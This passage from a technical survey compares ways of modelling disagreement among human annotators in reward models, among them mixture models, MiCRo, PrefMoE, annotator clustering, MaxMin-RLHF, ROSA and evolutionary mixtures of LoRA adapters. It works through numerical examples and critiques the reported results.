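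Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a different kind of small set, a portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal under many rules for combining people's preferences. A developer wouldn't have to choose in advance between, say, raising average satisfaction and protecting the worst-off group. However, a policy that is best under one of these rules can still be a compromise between groups, so the portfolio may not include a policy specialized for each group.

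A developer could also combine calibration with quality-diversity search. Finding good members is the hard part of calibration. Once the members are fixed, choosing their weights is an ordinary least-squares problem. The search could supply the members from its archive, and the developer could fit their weights to the vote shares. The developer should still keep members with almost no weight if they match identified annotators, since a small group's model would often get that little weight.

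A fair comparison would give both methods the same frozen embeddings, training comparisons and number of members. It would then measure calibration error and annotator coverage on held-out choices. Community Alignment has the data for both measures.

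## Comparison with mixture models and group-specific reward models

A pairwise-calibrated ensemble fits its members to vote shares. A mixture model instead tries to explain where the votes came from. It assumes that annotators belong to K hidden groups, each with its own reward function, and it learns the functions and the groups' sizes together. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y1 to y2 on prompt x is

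P = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(y1) − r_k(y2)).

Here r_k is the reward function of group k, also called a component, and w_k(x) is the group's weight on prompt x. The weights add up to 1. Simpler mixtures use the same weights for every prompt.

### How a mixture separates groups

The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable that person's choices are under each component, and divide the person between the components in proportion to these probabilities and the current weights.
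2. Refit each component to its share of the choices, and set its weight to its share of the annotators. Then return to step 1.

Suppose ten annotators each choose four times between a long and a short answer. Seven always choose the long one and three always choose the short one. For simplicity, each component is just a probability of choosing the long answer. Component 1 starts at 60% and component 2 at 50%, with equal weights.

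Choosing the long answer four times has a probability of 0.6⁴ = 0.13 under component 1 and 0.5⁴ = 0.06 under component 2, so annotators who did this are assigned 67% to component 1. Annotators who chose the short answer four times are assigned only 29% to it. After three rounds, the two groups have separated almost completely.

If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, the method has to divide every choice separately. Component 1 then receives 55% of each long choice and 44% of each short one, and the result is very different:

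| Round | Component 1, identities known | Component 2, identities known | Component 1, identities missing | Component 2, identities missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 74% | 66% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 74% | 66% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 66% |

Without identities, fitting stops after one round because the weighted average of the two components is already 70%. The mixture predicts the vote perfectly, but both components favour the long answer and neither represents the minority. A different starting point could have led to two pure components that fit equally well. Real reward functions must fit many prompts at once, which narrows the possibilities, but only to the extent that the developer's assumptions about their form are right.

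Components can also collapse into one. If both start at the same value, each receives half of every annotator's weight, so both move to 70% and never separate, even when annotator identities are known.

A mixture model can fail to represent a small group even when fitting works as intended. Suppose 95% of annotators form two equal camps that disagree on 10% of comparisons, and the other 5% disagree with both camps on half. If a two-component mixture gives one component to each camp, it mispredicts only the small group, on 5% × 50% = 2.5% of all comparisons. If it gives one component to the small group, the two camps share the other, and it mispredicts one of them on 47.5% × 10% = 4.75%. The better fit therefore uses both components for the majority, even though the small group disagrees more. A third component would solve the problem, but the developer would have to know to add it.

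### MiCRo: hidden groups and a router

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, put a mixture of linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. For each prompt, a small router network sets how much weight each head gets. They train the heads and router together by gradient descent instead of alternating between steps.

They justify the mixture with a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. The extra loss is at least

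2ρK × the average variance between the groups' preference probabilities,

where ρ is the smallest group's share. For two firm camps of 70% and 30%, this gives 2 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.3 nats (the unit of the training loss), and the true figure is 0.61. (The published formula averages each group's probabilities over random pairs of responses before comparing groups. That average is always 50%, so the variance would be zero. Comparing the groups pair by pair, as here, repairs it.)

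The theorem compares the single model with a predictor that knows each annotator's group. A mixture that doesn't know who is asking also predicts 70%, so its loss is the same 0.61. The mixture does better than the single model only when the prompt, the person's earlier choices or other information shows which component to use.

Shen and colleagues add a penalty that is lowest when all the weights are equal. This helps prevent one head from taking over, but it makes groups of unequal size harder to represent. In the 70/30 example, the loss is lowest when both heads have a weight of 50% and their probabilities of choosing the long answer average 70%. If one head always chose the short answer, that average could be at most 50%, so the best solution can't include such a head.

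The hidden groups in their experiments were not groups of people. HelpSteer2 rates responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity, and a second dataset, RPR, covers nine, including clarity and humour. The researchers turned the judgments on each quality into separate comparisons, mixed them together, and checked whether the heads could recover the qualities. They then trained the router on 50 examples per quality, each with a description of what the user wanted. Average accuracy was:

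| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo with its router | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo's best head for each quality | 81.1% | 92.1% |

The results in the last row are optimistic because the researchers picked the best heads using the test data, and RPR has only 53 to 104 test comparisons per quality. The router's results are more realistic. Its gain over a single model is large on RPR but only two points on HelpSteer2. When the researchers trained on a large general dataset and tested on RPR, the gain was 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%).

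Many of the heads also duplicated each other. Of the ten heads trained on RPR, six did well on creativity and storytelling but usually ranked the clearer or more factual response lower. Three did the reverse, and only one did well on both clarity and humour. The heads therefore differed mainly along one broad contrast. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated, and found that too many heads did less harm than too few.

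The router's training also involves something close to a winner-takes-all rule. For each example, it sets a target weight for every head in proportion to

old weight × p^(1/τ),

where p is the probability the head gave to the user's choice. With τ = 1, this is the same calculation as step 1 of expectation-maximisation. On HelpSteer2 the researchers used τ = 0.001. Starting from equal weights, a head that gave the choice a probability of 0.80 would then receive about 290,000 times the weight of one that gave it 0.79. Careless choices could therefore send the router to the wrong head, unless it sees enough examples for the mistakes to average out.

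### PrefMoE: from 10 annotators to 100

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on simulated robots. Annotators watched pairs of movements and chose the better one in each pair. The reward model has four components, called experts, and a router that weights them based on the whole movement.

PrefMoE averages the experts' scores before applying σ, so each movement gets a single score. The mixture formula averages the experts' probabilities instead. PrefMoE can apply different standards to different movements, but it can't give two people opposite rankings of the same pair.

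The researchers varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, PrefMoE was barely better than the same model with one expert. With 100, its average score on walking and running tasks was 6.9 points higher (84.3 against 77.4). The single-expert model got worse as the pool grew, while PrefMoE hardly changed. Going from one expert to two added 4.2 points, and going from two to four added another 2.7.

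Yuan and colleagues conclude that PrefMoE's experts had learned the annotators' different criteria, but resistance to noise could produce the same pattern. When they reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and the single-expert model kept 74%. Random reversals contain no criteria to learn, so the experts must have helped in some other way. The final scores also measured how well robots performed standard tasks, not how well the model predicted each annotator.

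In the experiment, the router collapsed when there was no penalty for uneven use of the experts. It sent everything to one expert within the first 1,000 of the 10,000 training epochs.

### Clustering the annotators

If a dataset records which annotator made each choice, a developer can sort the annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes a form of expectation-maximisation that assigns each annotator wholly to the reward model that best explains all their choices, then refits the models.

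Their experiment used a simpler procedure. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, learned 16 numbers describing each of 21 annotators, and used these to divide the annotators into two groups. The two groups' reward models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on all annotators.

These results are weak evidence about clustering, because all three models' accuracy was close to chance. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models reached 71.4% on Reddit summaries, so the task is learnable. The comparison also needs the pooled model's accuracy on each group, since one group may be easier to predict.

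The groups may also be unstable. When the researchers described each annotator with 8 numbers, the most similar pair they list had a similarity of 0.80. With 16 numbers, a different pair was most similar, at 0.45. A developer could check stability by clustering the annotators twice, on separate halves of their comparisons, and counting how many people stay grouped together.

### Training for the worst-off group

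*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses a mixture differently. It learns the groups' reward functions, then trains one policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group the policy serves worst, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the 70/30 example, suppose each group gets a reward of 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other. If the policy gives the long answer with probability q, the majority's average reward is q and the minority's is 1 − q. Ignoring the penalty, the lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5. Everyone then gets their preferred answer half the time, whereas always giving the long answer would satisfy 70% of people every time and the rest never. If a third answer gave both groups a reward of 0.8, the policy would always give that answer. The method protects minorities through compromise, while a population of models could give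 each group what it prefers.

The groups' rewards are not directly comparable. Adding ten to all of the majority's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes the minority the worst-off group whatever the policy does. The policy would then always give the short answer. Developers have to put the scores on a common scale first, and they can't determine which scale is fair from comparisons within each group.

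Later researchers kept parts of this approach. Shen and colleagues use its mixture as their fixed-weight baseline. In their own method, they let the weights depend on the prompt and leave out the rule that protects the worst-off group. Shapira and colleagues treat that rule as one of several possible rules in their portfolio.

### One model with uncertain rewards

Some methods represent disagreement without a separate model for each group. The diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues produces a range of scores for each response. During training, a small network on top of a frozen language model learns to remove random noise added to known ratings. To score a new response, the network turns pure noise into a score in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may form several clusters.

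The average of those scores works well as an ordinary reward model, scoring 66.2 across a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data. The reward model that supplied the frozen network scored 64.3 with its original single-score output, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of network.

The clusters also reflect human disagreement to some extent. For helpfulness, the scores formed separate clusters on 63.2% of responses that had received both low and high ratings, but still did so on 37.6% of responses where people's ratings were within one point of each other. The model draws scores for each response separately, so it can't show whether the people who dislike one response are the same people who like another.

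GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy on many reward functions. Their method, ROSA, samples n responses and a random reward function R, then scores the set by its best member:

E[ max_i R(y_i) ].

A second response of the same kind adds nothing to the set, so the policy learns to include a response that suits each reward function. In a test with two opposite rewards, a small model had to write either odd or even numbers. Ordinary training made no progress because the rewards cancelled out, but with ROSA the model learned to write each kind about half the time.

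Rare groups can still get nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for the case where each reward function accepts exactly one response. Applying their formula to groups of 60%, 35% and 5% gives these probabilities for each group's preferred response:

| Responses per set | 60% group | 35% group | 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| 8 | 43% | 38% | 19% |

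With sets of two to four responses, the policy never produces what the smallest group wants. Larger sets give that group more than its share, because the bigger groups have usually already found something they like. ROSA needs someone to supply the reward functions, which could come from a mixture or a quality-diversity archive. A user would then have to pick from several responses each time, instead of choosing a suitable model once.

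### Evolution against gradients in a mixture of adapters

*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) tests whether evolution improves a mixture that gradient descent already trains. Its models predict text and use no preference data, but it isolates the effect of evolution more carefully than the experiments on populations of language models do.

The system has a frozen language model with about 150 million weights, 16 LoRA adapters, and a router that picks four adapters for each input. The adapters and router train by gradient descent for 25,000 steps. After the first 2,000 steps, a birth-and-death cycle runs every 1,000 steps:

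1. Score each adapter on held-out text and delete the worst.
2. Blend the deleted adapter into the most similar survivor, with a weight of 20%.
3. Fill the empty place. In 30% of cases the new adapter is random, and in 70% it is a mutated copy of a successful one.

Kumaresan tested five on/off combinations of the birth-and-death cycle, a redesigned router and a different scoring method, with three runs of each. The new router improved prediction by 0.043 nats, which lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by about 4%. The cycle worsened prediction by 0.028 nats, which raised perplexity by about 3%. This result was borderline significant (p = 0.047 in one comparison and 0.074 in another), but the cycle worsened prediction in every run. The scoring method made no clear difference.

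The biggest improvement came from changing how the system chose among its adapters. The old router had collapsed, picking the same four adapters for biology, code, science and general text and never using the other twelve. In the new router, raising one adapter's score no longer lowers the others' scores, every adapter has a minimum score, and the router receives a richer description of the text.

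The records of one run suggest why the cycle did badly. Of the 22 adapters deleted, nine were new ones that were deleted at their first review, before they had time to learn. Every deleted adapter scored exactly 0 or −1/64, so the measurement may have been too coarse to identify the worst one. Turning off the blending step didn't identify the cause, because perplexity got 3.2% worse in one run, 1.7% better in another and 0.2% worse in a third.

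### The synthetic task

Kumaresan also built a task with known answers. It has 128 symbols in four blocks of 32, and within each block, each symbol is nearly always followed by one particular other symbol. An adapter can learn one block's rule, and the router has to send each block to the right adapters.

The evolutionary method here was an evolution strategy, which belongs to the same family as EGGROLL and keeps no archive. At each step it ranks 32 random changes to the weights and moves towards the better ones. The table gives the loss after 1,500 steps, where guessing at random among all symbols gives 4.852:

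| Starting point | What training changes | Gradient descent | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter already knows one block | Router only | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| Random adapters | Router and adapters | 4.898 | 4.835 |
| 5,000 steps of gradient training (loss 4.549) | Router and adapters | 4.369 | 4.815 at best |

In the first test, a random router has a loss of 0.089 and a perfect one has a loss of 0.042. Evolution closed 56% of that gap and gradient descent closed 0.2%. The router uses four adapters and leaves out the rest, so the gradient contains no information about whether an unused adapter would have done better, but evolution can test that adapter directly.

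Evolution helped little in the other tests. With random adapters, neither method learned much. When evolution started from a partly trained system, it undid most of the progress. In a longer test, 5,000 steps of evolution followed by 1,500 of gradient descent ended at 4.693, worse than the 4.386 reached by 6,500 steps of gradient descent alone. Kumaresan concludes that evolution helps only when the adapters are already aligned with the task.

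This conclusion is weaker because the successful test changed only the router, while the others searched about 557,000 weights at once. As with the linear heads, random changes are much less efficient in so many dimensions, so the size of the search may explain part of the difference.

The other problem is step size. Kumaresan found that smaller mutations did even more damage to the partly trained system. But the update rule divides each mutation by its own size, so the steps stay about the same length however small the mutations are. Tiny mutations barely change the loss, which makes the ranking unreliable, so the search takes a full-sized step in a nearly random direction. A smaller learning rate might have preserved the earlier training, but the study kept it at 1 throughout.

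### How far this carries over to preferences

An aligned adapter corresponds to a reward model that already suits some annotator group, and the router corresponds to whatever decides which model serves each person. If the pattern holds for preferences, developers should first train specialists with gradients and use evolution only for choices that have no gradient. CycleQD fits this pattern because it began with three trained experts, whereas EvoPref began with small random adapters.

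A developer may not need evolution to choose a model for a person either. With ten trained reward models and 20 comparisons from that person, the developer can test all ten. Even with 16 adapters, there are only 1,820 ways to pick four. Evolution becomes more useful when there are too many combinations to test, or when people can judge only a finished response.

The harm from the birth-and-death cycle is weak evidence against quality-diversity search. The cycle deletes the worst adapter in the whole population, and MAP-Elites avoids that kind of competition. Text prediction also has one correct answer for everyone, so an adapter that predicts worse is worse, whereas a minority's reward model can have low pooled accuracy without being a worse model. The early deletion of new adapters is still a useful warning for any search that combines evolution with gradient training, because an untrained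 specialist needs protection until it has learned something.

### Search, ensembles and mixtures side by side

No experiment has compared all three approaches on the same annotators, so this table draws on separate studies and worked examples:

| | Quality-diversity search | Ensemble | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identities | Needed to score each model by its own annotators | Not needed to match vote shares, but needed to check whether members match people | Optional, but without them components can fit the votes and match nobody |
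| Unknown groups | Finds them only if the descriptor separates them | New random seeds rarely find them | Can find them from repeated choices by the same people |
| Rare groups | Can keep a cell, if they supply enough comparisons to train and test a model | Averaging hides them, and leaving them out adds little calibration error | A larger group's component often absorbs them |
| Compute | Seconds to minutes to score a million linear heads, but decades of GPU time for a million adapters | One training run per member, or less with shared layers | One joint run, which took MiCRo up to four hours on four GPUs |
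| Signs of failure | Filled cells whose models predict no better than guessing | Members that all rank contested responses the same way | One component with nearly all the weight, or several that make the same choices |
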